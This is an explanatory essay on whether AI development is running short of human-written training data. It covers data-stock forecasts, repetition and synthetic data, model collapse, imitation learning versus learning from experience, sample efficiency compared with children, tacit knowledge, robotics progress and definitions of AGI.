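Epoch's 2022 forecast put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. Llama 3's training data exceeded that amount in 2024 without any obvious crisis. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give two reasons the forecast was wrong. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which multiplied their estimate by five. Developers could also train on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five.

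The revised estimate of the effective stock was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For example, keeping a fifth of the indexed web and counting it three times gives roughly that total. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that a single model would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. They said it could happen sooner if companies trained small models on a great deal of text to make them cheap to run. In their most extreme scenario of this kind, the text would have run out in 2025.

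In January 2025 Elon Musk claimed that AI companies had exhausted human training data in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes such claims and mentions that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also said the world has reached "peak data". Three months after Musk's remark, Alibaba released Qwen3, which was trained on more than twice as much data as Llama 3.

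The largest text training sets with published sizes in 2026 are about an eighth or a ninth of Epoch's 300 trillion tokens. If they keep growing at the rate they have since Llama 3, about 50% a year, they will reach that total around 2032. This projection is based on very few published numbers, and companies that keep theirs secret could be well ahead. Epoch's median estimate of 2028 now looks early but still possible.

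Slow growth could itself be a sign of scarcity, since developers may run short of text worth adding long before they have used all the text that exists. The kind of text they add has also changed. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 21.6 terabytes of released training data, of which about a quarter is web and question-answering text. The rest is mathematical solutions, programming exercises, planning, games and rewritten documents. Trinity Large's developers generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic (model-written) text for a training run of 17 trillion tokens.

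Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models were reportedly already generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, which is about half that yearly total.

### Reading the same text again

Repetition works well for a few passes and then stops paying. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained several hundred models with different amounts of repetition, and fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text was worth. If a developer has *U* unique tokens and reads them again *R* times after the first pass, the result is about as good as training once on

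*U* · (1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4)))

tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, which is almost as good as having four times as much. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times and forty passes about 15 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times, and training costs keep rising all the while.

Repeating training data helps considerably when building a model for Tamil. Agaram's developers repeated the better kinds of model-written task three times and the weaker kinds about 1.8 times. For a company that already has most of the good text on the web, repetition delays running out of data by a few years at most at the growth rates Epoch assumed, and Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes it.

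### Training on what models write

Synthetic text is unlimited, but a model that learns only from other models gets worse. In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a training set for the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original articles in every generation's training set, the damage was minor.

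Suppose one word in a thousand is "heron", and each model writes a thousand words for the next one to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of those words is "heron". A model trained without the word never writes it, so no later model can learn it. Common words hardly ever disappear this way. Rare words, unusual opinions and odd facts disappear first, and each generation is more uniform than the one before.

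Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Shumailov's experiment threw away most or all of the human text at every step, which developers have no reason to do. In a simple statistical model they analysed, the error due to noise grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's output replaced the earlier data. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, this error never exceeded about 1.64 times its original value. So collapse is avoidable as long as developers keep the human record and can tell which text belongs to it. This is probably one reason DeepSeek filters mass-produced pages out of its web data, a measure that *DeepSeek-V4* links to the risk of collapse.

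Avoiding collapse isn't enough, because synthetic text also has to teach the model something. Karpathy is wary of using it carelessly. He told Patel that models' outputs are "silently collapsed", meaning that each one looks fine but they vary little as a group. ChatGPT seems to know only about three jokes, and a model that comments on the same book chapter ten times will write much the same thing each time. People get more out of a book because it prompts thoughts of their own, which they argue about with others. Karpathy would like models to do something comparable during pretraining, but says nobody knows how to keep enough variety in the results.

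Synthetic text is most useful where something other than the model supplies the missing information. A program can check solutions to mathematics problems and discard the wrong ones, so the text that remains is better than the model's average output. A rewritten document takes its facts from the original, and the rewriting may only make a badly organised page easier to learn from. In history or literature, a developer who has no checker and no new source documents mostly gets back what the model had already learned. Synthetic data can therefore make a training set much larger without making the human record in it more complete.

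### Whether imitation has a ceiling

A system that learns by predicting what people write might never become better than those people. Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", made this objection on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. If an agent expects a door to open and it stays shut, the agent finds out it was wrong. A language model in ordinary use makes no such prediction about the world, so nothing that happens next can correct it.

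Earlier that year, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, had set out an alternative in an essay called "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the world, such as a measured heart rate or an exam result, instead of from a human judge's opinion of an answer. In their example, a system trained on human reasoning from a few centuries ago would have analysed every physical problem in Newton's terms. People moved on to relativity and quantum mechanics after experiments contradicted their predictions, and the texts of Newton's time did not contain those results.

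Go provides some evidence for their side. In 2017 DeepMind trained two networks of the same design, one to predict the moves of human experts and the other only by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting expert moves, but within a day the second was playing better Go.

Karpathy replied to Sutton in an essay and later in his own conversation with Patel. He thinks Sutton wants to build animals, and that this rests on a mistake about how animals learn. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It has no time to learn this from rewards, so evolution must have built most of it in. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a model to imitate the documents people have put on the internet, so that it starts with a good deal of knowledge and skill. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution", and he describes the resulting models as ghosts rather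 than animals.

In OpenAI's early years, he also worked on an unsuccessful project to build agents that learned to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents began with no knowledge and pressed keys more or less at random, so they almost never earned the rewards they needed to learn. Such agents work much better now that developers build them on top of language models.

Patel answered on Sutton's behalf that evolution mainly gives an animal a way of learning, not knowledge. Karpathy largely accepted this but thought that pretraining also gives a model more than knowledge.

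The two sides disagree less than it seems about the limits of imitating humans. Karpathy says that reinforcement learning lets models discover solutions "that a human might never come up with", so he concedes that imitation alone is not enough. Silver and Sutton use the example of AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on human work and then produced a hundred million of its own. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether starting from human text later holds a system back, and there is little evidence either way.

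### The chess model that beat its teachers

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them in one limited way, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of online games. They did not give the networks board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from the games of players rated up to 1,000, which is beginner level, another from players rated up to 1,300 and another from players rated up to 1,500.

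The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses something other than its favourite option. If the model gives move *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature τ it usually plays that move with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1 the model copies its training data. As the temperature falls towards zero, it almost always plays the likeliest move.

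Suppose that three weak players each find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, which is different for each player. A model trained on all three gives the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays as badly as they do. At 0.5 it plays the right move 57% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature is in effect taking a vote among the players, which the right move wins because they make different mistakes.

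At temperatures close to zero, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A player at that level should win about 95% of the points against someone rated 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where a typical player might blunder but most would not. They also proved that, in their idealised setting, a model at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores.

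The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its data. Voting removes the errors that people make individually but makes their shared errors more frequent. If all three players in the example had made the same mistake, the model would have given that mistake a probability of 60%, and at a temperature of 0.1 it would have played the right move less than 2% of the time.

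Much the same should apply to text. A model can be more careful than the average doctor whose writing it learned from, and it can combine the knowledge of people who have never met. Zhang and colleagues' proof also covers teachers who are each expert in one area and very poor in the others, and a model trained on their work can outperform all of them overall. But voting could not have corrected Newton's errors, because all the voters would have shared them.

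### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a better test than chess between beginners, because a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found an argument that settled problem 728 in a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so the proof is about as certain as a proof can be. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously by AI. He added that people had proved similar results by similar methods, so the proof goes beyond what people had written, but not very far.

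A laboratory's claims deserve more caution when no program has checked the proofs. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet released. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had probably answered six correctly. It withdrew one of the six after outside mathematicians looked at the proofs. Five out of ten would still be an impressive score, but the episode shows that even experts at the company could not reliably tell a correct proof from one that was convincing but wrong. AI companies have made larger claims since, and mathematicians may need months to assess any proofs that no program has checked.

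OpenAI's models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so these results don't show what imitation alone could have achieved. They do count against the idea that a system which starts from human text can never get past it. Both sides of the dispute have some support, since the models learned their mathematics from people and then improved by finding out which of their own answers were right. Lean can check a proof in seconds, while a clinical trial takes years. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will probably have to learn from real experiments to surpass what people know about the physical world.

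## What brains learn from less data, and what the record leaves out

The case for designed minds assumes that they lack nothing indispensable that evolution supplied, but they may lack sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of skill with little data. By early adolescence, a child has heard or read on the order of 100 million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed about as many in two of its at least 350,000 training steps.

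### Counting words and counting bytes

Someone who takes in 20,000 words a day will reach 100 million before turning fourteen. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many.

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of Optimal Brain Damage, prefers to count what comes in through the eyes. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. That gives

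2 × 10⁶ × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At four bytes per token, Llama 3's training text comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes.

| What is counted | Child | Llama 3 | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10⁸ by early adolescence | 1.1 × 10¹³ | The model, by a factor of about 110,000 |
| Raw bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ by age four | 6 × 10¹³ | The child, by a factor of about 2 |

The word count leaves out nearly everything a child perceives. A child who hears "cup" usually sees a cup as well, hears the speaker's tone and can ask for the cup. The comparison also leaves out how much each learns. Llama 3 learned several languages, a lot of programming and more medicine than a teenager knows. A model that had to learn only what a teenager knows might need much less text.

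The byte count has the opposite fault, because it counts a second spent staring at the ceiling the same as a second spent watching someone tie a knot. Most of what the eyes send is predictable from what they sent a moment earlier. If a child's visual input could be compressed a hundredfold, as video often can, it would shrink to about 1.2 terabytes. Llama 3's text, at 2.5 bits per token, would shrink to 4.7 terabytes, so the model would again have more data than the child. With 25-fold compression of the visual input, the two would be about equal. The retina already compresses the signal somewhat before it reaches the optic nerve, so the right factor is hard to guess.

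Blind children receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data that LeCun counts, yet they learn to talk and reason much as other children do. This is evidence against the view that visual data accounts for most of what children learn, though blind children still learn a great deal about the world through touch and hearing.

Both counts also assume a passive learner. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked judged depth normally, while the ones in the basket at first did not. Children also choose where to look and what to pick up, whereas a model doesn't choose its text during pretraining.

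### Training a model on a child's share of words

A more direct test is to give a model only as many words as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Its main track, Strict, allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. The organisers supply a text collection that includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles, though teams may assemble their own.

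*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. For the first time, the challenge limited models to roughly ten passes through the text, partly because no child hears the same sentence dozens of times. The BLiMP test gives a model pairs of sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Some of the models did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, they did worse than both the Llama model and people.

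Progress between years was modest. The best new entry in the Strict track averaged 58.4 on the language tests, while GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, reached 63.0 under the new rules. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. In the Strict-Small track, the best new entry beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but changes to the architecture or the training objective worked better.

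Adding pictures has not helped so far, which counts against LeCun's view. Nobody beat the organisers' image-and-text models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored below them. This evidence is weak, because the contest supplied the images in a pre-processed form that may have limited the models.

In a review of the first contest, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-scale amount of text, but that the models did not learn them in a cognitively plausible way. Consistent with this, the 2025 Strict-Small entry with the best language score got only 8.4 on a separate measure of how closely its behaviour matched people's, such as whether readers slowed down at words the model had given a low probability. Another entry scored 31.5 on that measure but did worse on language.

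The BabyLM models also couldn't reliably use instructions or examples in the prompt, an ability more important than grammar. The organisers had wanted to test them this way, but found that 100 million words of training were too few. Transformers need induction heads to do this, and Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which these formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Young children can often copy a new game after watching it once. In another study from the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

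The contest is spreading to other languages. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a model on recordings of what one child saw and heard. The boy wore a head camera from time to time between the ages of six months and two years. The recordings total 61 hours, about 1% of his waking life in that period, and include about 37,500 transcribed utterances.

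The model turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training moved the two lists closer together if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and further apart if they did not. No labels linked words to objects, so the model had to learn from many moments that "ball" tended to occur with round things.

The researchers then gave it a word and four pictures taken from the boy's recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored 67%. When the test used clean photographs of objects, taken from other sources, the child-trained model was right only about 35% of the time.

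A general learning method can connect some words to objects using a small sample of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of words. But the model succeeded mostly with concrete nouns in familiar settings, and it started from a written transcript, whereas the child had to find the words in a stream of sound.

### Getting more from the same text

Another approach is to keep the text fixed and use far more computation to train on it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues limited the training text to 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, and asked how good a model could become with unlimited computation.

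The usual remedies soon failed. With too many passes or too many parameters, the models began to fit quirks of their particular text and did worse on new text. The researchers dealt with this through weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step:

*w* ← *w* − η · (∂*L*/∂*w* + λ · *w*)

A weight then stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, which makes it costly to memorise a phrase that appears once. Developers normally set λ to about 0.1. With so little text, the best value for the larger models was 3.2. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, following

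0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, so making it larger still would hardly help.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped. Models that start from different random numbers seem to learn different features of the same text. Three models of 300 million parameters together did better than the formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues estimated that combining all these methods could match the best standard result with 5.17 times less text. One small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

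The factor of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. In a more practical result, the method did better with 4 billion tokens of further training on mathematics than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

The winner of the 2025 Strict track for language tasks was a diffusion model, which learns by filling in randomly hidden words. Other researchers had reported that such models learn more from limited text than models that predict the next word. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues found that this was largely because the next-word models had been trained with too little weight decay. Raising weight decay well above the usual setting lowered the diffusion model's loss from 3.60 to 3.48 and the next-word model's from 3.88 to 3.42. Hiding some words still helped a next-word model trained with strong weight decay, about as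 much as giving it 1.3 times as much text.

If every improvement were fivefold and they all multiplied, closing a 110,000-fold gap would take about seven of them. That overstates what a model needs, since it usually has to learn more than a child does. But the experiments show that some of the gap came from standard methods that nobody had tuned for scarce text, because text had been plentiful. More text can still make up for poor sample efficiency on most subjects people write about, but not in a new branch of science or at a company whose procedures fill a few hundred pages.

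### Whether evolution gave the brain a head start

Perhaps children need little data because they don't start from nothing. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which lets them learn quickly. In a set of slides, Zador makes the stronger claim that animal learning is no better than machine learning.

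It is hard to explain how the structure fits into a genome of at most 0.8 gigabytes. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 36.5 bits, so a list of where each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses leads would take up some 460 terabytes, more than 500,000 times the size of the genome, even without the strength of each connection. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits, which would fit easily in its genome's 200 million.

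Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Since the human genome can't list the connections, it must contain rules for making them, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours of another type". Such rules can wire up a brain of any size, but it's less obvious whether they can also pass on a particular skill.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with artificial networks. They gave every neuron a binary label, a little like the chemical markers on a real cell. A small "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Applied to every pair, it produced all the weights of a much larger network. The procedure was:

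1. Train the large network on a task for a few steps.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the large network's weights from the labels.
3. Build a new large network from the genomic network's output, which loses some detail.
4. Repeat, starting from the new network.

The researchers then measured how well a newly built network did before it had any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary full training |
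|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A short set of rules can therefore encode a skill. On the photograph task, the networks started further along the same learning curve, but then improved only at the ordinary rate. This supports the idea that evolution can supply knowledge more than the idea that it supplies a better way of learning.

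On related tasks the results were more encouraging. Shuvaev and colleagues took only the first layer from a network built for the photographs and used it in a new network that learned house numbers. The new network got half the answers right after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when the first layer was copied directly from a trained network. The compressed version seems to have kept general features of images and dropped details of the old task. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary networks often learned to slide along on their backs or tumble on their heads, since this earned as much reward. Networks built through the bottleneck ran normally, and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), found that the weights a genomic network generates stay simple even in modules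 added late in a long series of tasks, while directly learned weights become more complicated.

The experiment differs from biology in two important ways. The genomic network copies what the large network learned, but parents can't write what they learn into their DNA. The compression in the experiment was also far milder than the brain's, which is a factor of 500,000 or more.

Humans are born with some head start, since newborns will follow a face-like pattern with their eyes within an hour of birth. But evolution didn't select our ancestors for algebra or driving, and people learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice. If evolution helps with these, it must be through something general, such as a sense of how objects move and what other people want. Engineers can try to supply this general ability in other ways, perhaps through pretraining.

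### Whether pretraining resembles evolution or childhood

Karpathy thinks pretraining corresponds to evolution rather than to growing up. If so, the figure of 110,000 doesn't measure a weakness. In "Animals vs Ghosts" (2025), he calls pretraining a solution to the "cold start problem", because a network's billions of parameters need a dense source of information before rewards can teach the network anything.

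Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In his version, the genome resembles the source code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning resembles training.

| Biology | Karpathy's comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Pretraining | Engineers writing the code |
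| Genome | The pretrained weights, roughly | The training code |
| Learning in one lifetime | Later training on tasks | Training |

Byrnes argues that automated search is good at producing programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, but one run can take weeks on a supercomputer, so it makes more sense for people to write them than to search for them as evolution did. He notes that people had invented every successful learning algorithm up to that point.

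Byrnes compares a language model's training with a child's learning, and by that standard the model learns extremely slowly. Karpathy compares training with evolution. In his view, the model's need for trillions of tokens is unsurprising because they replace hundreds of millions of years of selection, and the proper test is how fast it learns afterwards. Google gave an example in 2024 using Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. With a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

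Patel suggested to Karpathy that learning from the prompt is the real counterpart of human learning within a lifetime, because pretraining creates that ability much as evolution created the human ability to learn. The BabyLM results support him, since models trained on little text largely lack the ability to learn from a prompt. This ability is also a partial exception to Byrnes's rule, because engineers wrote gradient descent, which then found the procedure that models use to learn from a prompt. Byrnes mentions that something like this happens in GPT-3, but doubts that it is the right kind of learning for human-level AI, because a model's weights don't change as it runs, while a person's knowledge keeps changing as they think.

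Neither comparison is exact. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that when a generation of animals dies, what its members learned is lost, so evolution cannot build on it directly, whereas pretraining passes on little except the results of human learning. It therefore seems fairer to judge sample efficiency by how much data a pretrained model needs to learn something new. Sometimes it needs very little, provided that the material fits in a prompt and resembles things described in its training data.

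### What people do not write down

A model can only learn from the record what somebody put there. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can say, and his best example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall turns the handlebars towards that side. The sharpness of the curve needed is proportional to

angle of lean / speed²

Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it doesn't help anyone stay upright. A language model can explain the rule and write a good beginner's guide, yet be unable to control a bicycle. The skill is in the timing and force of small movements, which riders don't describe because they aren't aware of them.

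Scientists depend on this kind of tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. The design had been published, but he found no laboratory that had succeeded using published articles alone. Those that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one. Often neither side knew which details mattered, such as the length of a particular wire.

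Failed attempts are missing because people have little to gain from publishing them. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with papers that journals had accepted before the results were known. Each paper's first hypothesis was checked, and it was confirmed in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the others. A model trained mostly on ordinary papers will learn that hypotheses are nearly always right.

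Failures can be very useful when someone records them. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College trained a program on old laboratory notebooks, which included reactions that had not worked. The program then chose conditions for making new crystals, and these succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions the chemists chose.

The record also contains more conclusions than reasoning. A published proof leaves out the failed approaches and why the author gave up on them, and a legal brief leaves out the arguments the lawyer rejected. This gap may matter less than it seems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to check and revise its own steps when rewarded only for correct answers, so a model can rediscover some of the missing reasoning where a program can check the result. Developers also pay experts to write out how they solve problems, and software projects often keep every earlier version of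 the code, with comments on what went wrong.

Most of these omissions could be fixed if people recorded more, using cameras, sensors and better notebooks. But someone would have to spend time and money making the new records, and the advantage of the existing record was that it had already been made.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. The tendency for tasks that are easy for people to be hard for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox.

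His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been selected for perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are extremely refined and people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent and people do it rather badly, so it is not hard for machines to do better. If he is right, engineers should have the most trouble with the oldest abilities. In his slides, Zador uses the same idea to propose building AI with the abilities of a mouse before attempting those that only humans have.

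A simpler explanation is that machines are good at whatever has plenty of data. People have written trillions of words about law and mathematics, but there is no comparable record of the forces in a hand folding a shirt. Video shows how the hand moves, but not how hard it grips. The two explanations make different predictions about walking, which evolved long ago but is easy to simulate. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel on one graphics processor. The robots learned to cross uneven ground in about twenty minutes, and the resulting controller also worked on a real robot.

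### Robots in 2026

The fastest progress has been in running. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor won a half marathon for robots in Beijing in about 50 minutes. The human record is about 57 minutes, and the previous year's winning robot took two hours and 40 minutes. A race has a public result, so it is better evidence than a company's video, although a marked course is much easier for a robot than a crowded street.

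AI is much further behind at manual tasks. RoboChallenge runs other developers' models on its own robots, on 30 tabletop tasks such as folding a dishcloth, after letting them train on demonstrations of each task. In January 2026 the leading model, Spirit v1.5, succeeded in about half of its attempts. The test is independent of the models' developers, but its organisers include a robotics company. Longer jobs are harder still. In a contest that Stanford researchers ran in late 2025, the winning system scored 26% on 50 simulated household chores, even with partial credit.

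Company demonstrations look far better. In January 2026 the American company Figure showed its humanoid robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes, without a human operator. A video of one success doesn't show how many attempts came before it. It can also be hard to tell whether a person is controlling the robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried the home robot NEO in October 2025, a person remotely operated it for every task she saw it do.

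In April 2026 Generalist reported that its model GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on several simple object-handling tasks, using only about an hour of data from the robot itself for each. If outsiders confirm this, it would show that a pretrained model can learn such skills from very little additional data, and would count against Moravec's view that they are hard because evolution had a long head start. But Generalist chose the tasks and measured the results itself, and a robot that can fold one kind of box 99% of the time may still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen.

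GEN-1 got its general skill from recordings of physical activity rather than from text. Generalist says it pretrained the model on more than half a million hours of these recordings, largely from devices that people wore on their hands while they worked. That is about thirty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

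## Barriers between present systems and human-level general intelligence

Most definitions of general intelligence leave out physical skill, such as the ability to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, even though a robot without it falls short of people. On purely mental work, the gap between the best systems and people depends partly on the definition, because the same system can meet one published definition and fail another.

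### What counts as human-level

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To measure this, they score systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as an AGI.

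| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but neither got any points for storing new memories. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Later models would probably do better than GPT-5 on several rows, especially reasoning about new problems.

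Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, even though it could not remember the previous day. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a single total can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an ordinary average and proposes a different measure. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, gives zero to any system that has a zero for any ability, including GPT-5. It comes closer to measuring whether a system could do a job that needs all ten abilities, while an ordinary average measures how much of human ability the system covers.

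*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much more demanding definition, under which AGI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No well-educated adult is an excellent tax lawyer, actuary and composer at once, so a system could meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and still be far from this one. The reverse is also possible, because a system that kept very good notes might outperform professionals without having any long-term memory of its own.

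ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A system that already knew every profession but needed a million examples to learn a new one would not meet this definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a definition based on profit rather than ability, which would count a system as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has also earned billions.

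No present system clearly meets any of the three definitions based on ability.

### Learning after release

People keep learning at work for decades, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Developers could keep training the model on whatever it encounters, but training on new material tends to erase what the network learned earlier.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, explain why a network can forget an old task when it is trained on a new one. Gradient descent reduces the average error over the examples it receives. If all of those examples come from the new task, nothing in the calculation protects performance on the old one.

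A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose that its output is

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and that it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1. Engineers now train it to answer 3 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. Only *w*₁ affects that answer, so gradient descent raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ alone. The network now answers 4 to the old question. Yet the weights 3 and −1 would have answered both questions correctly, and gradient descent finds them if the engineers train on both examples together.

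The network had room for both answers, so lack of capacity was not the problem. Erden and Faltings make the same point about large networks, which keep their old skills when engineers mix old examples in with new ones, a method called "replay". They consider replay impractical for a system that must learn over a long lifetime, because the store of old examples keeps growing. Many other remedies require somebody to mark where one task ends and the next begins, which seldom happens in real life. Erden and Faltings are promoting their own design, but few researchers would dispute their description of the problem.

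Developers mostly avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone and putting new information in the prompt. In November 2026, IT之家's weekly model ranking, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), listed million-token context windows for nearly all of the leading models whose window size it gave. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or about five weeks of language for someone who takes in 20,000 words a day. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gave for a Llama model, a single conversation that filled the window would require 320 gigabytes of working data, though newer designs need less.

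Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long prompts in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. They argue that long prompts require a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and do not scale to work that builds up over weeks. Searching a database of saved notes takes less computation and works well for facts such as a customer's address or an office's rules. It works less well for skills, because the model has to work out how to apply the notes each time it reads them.

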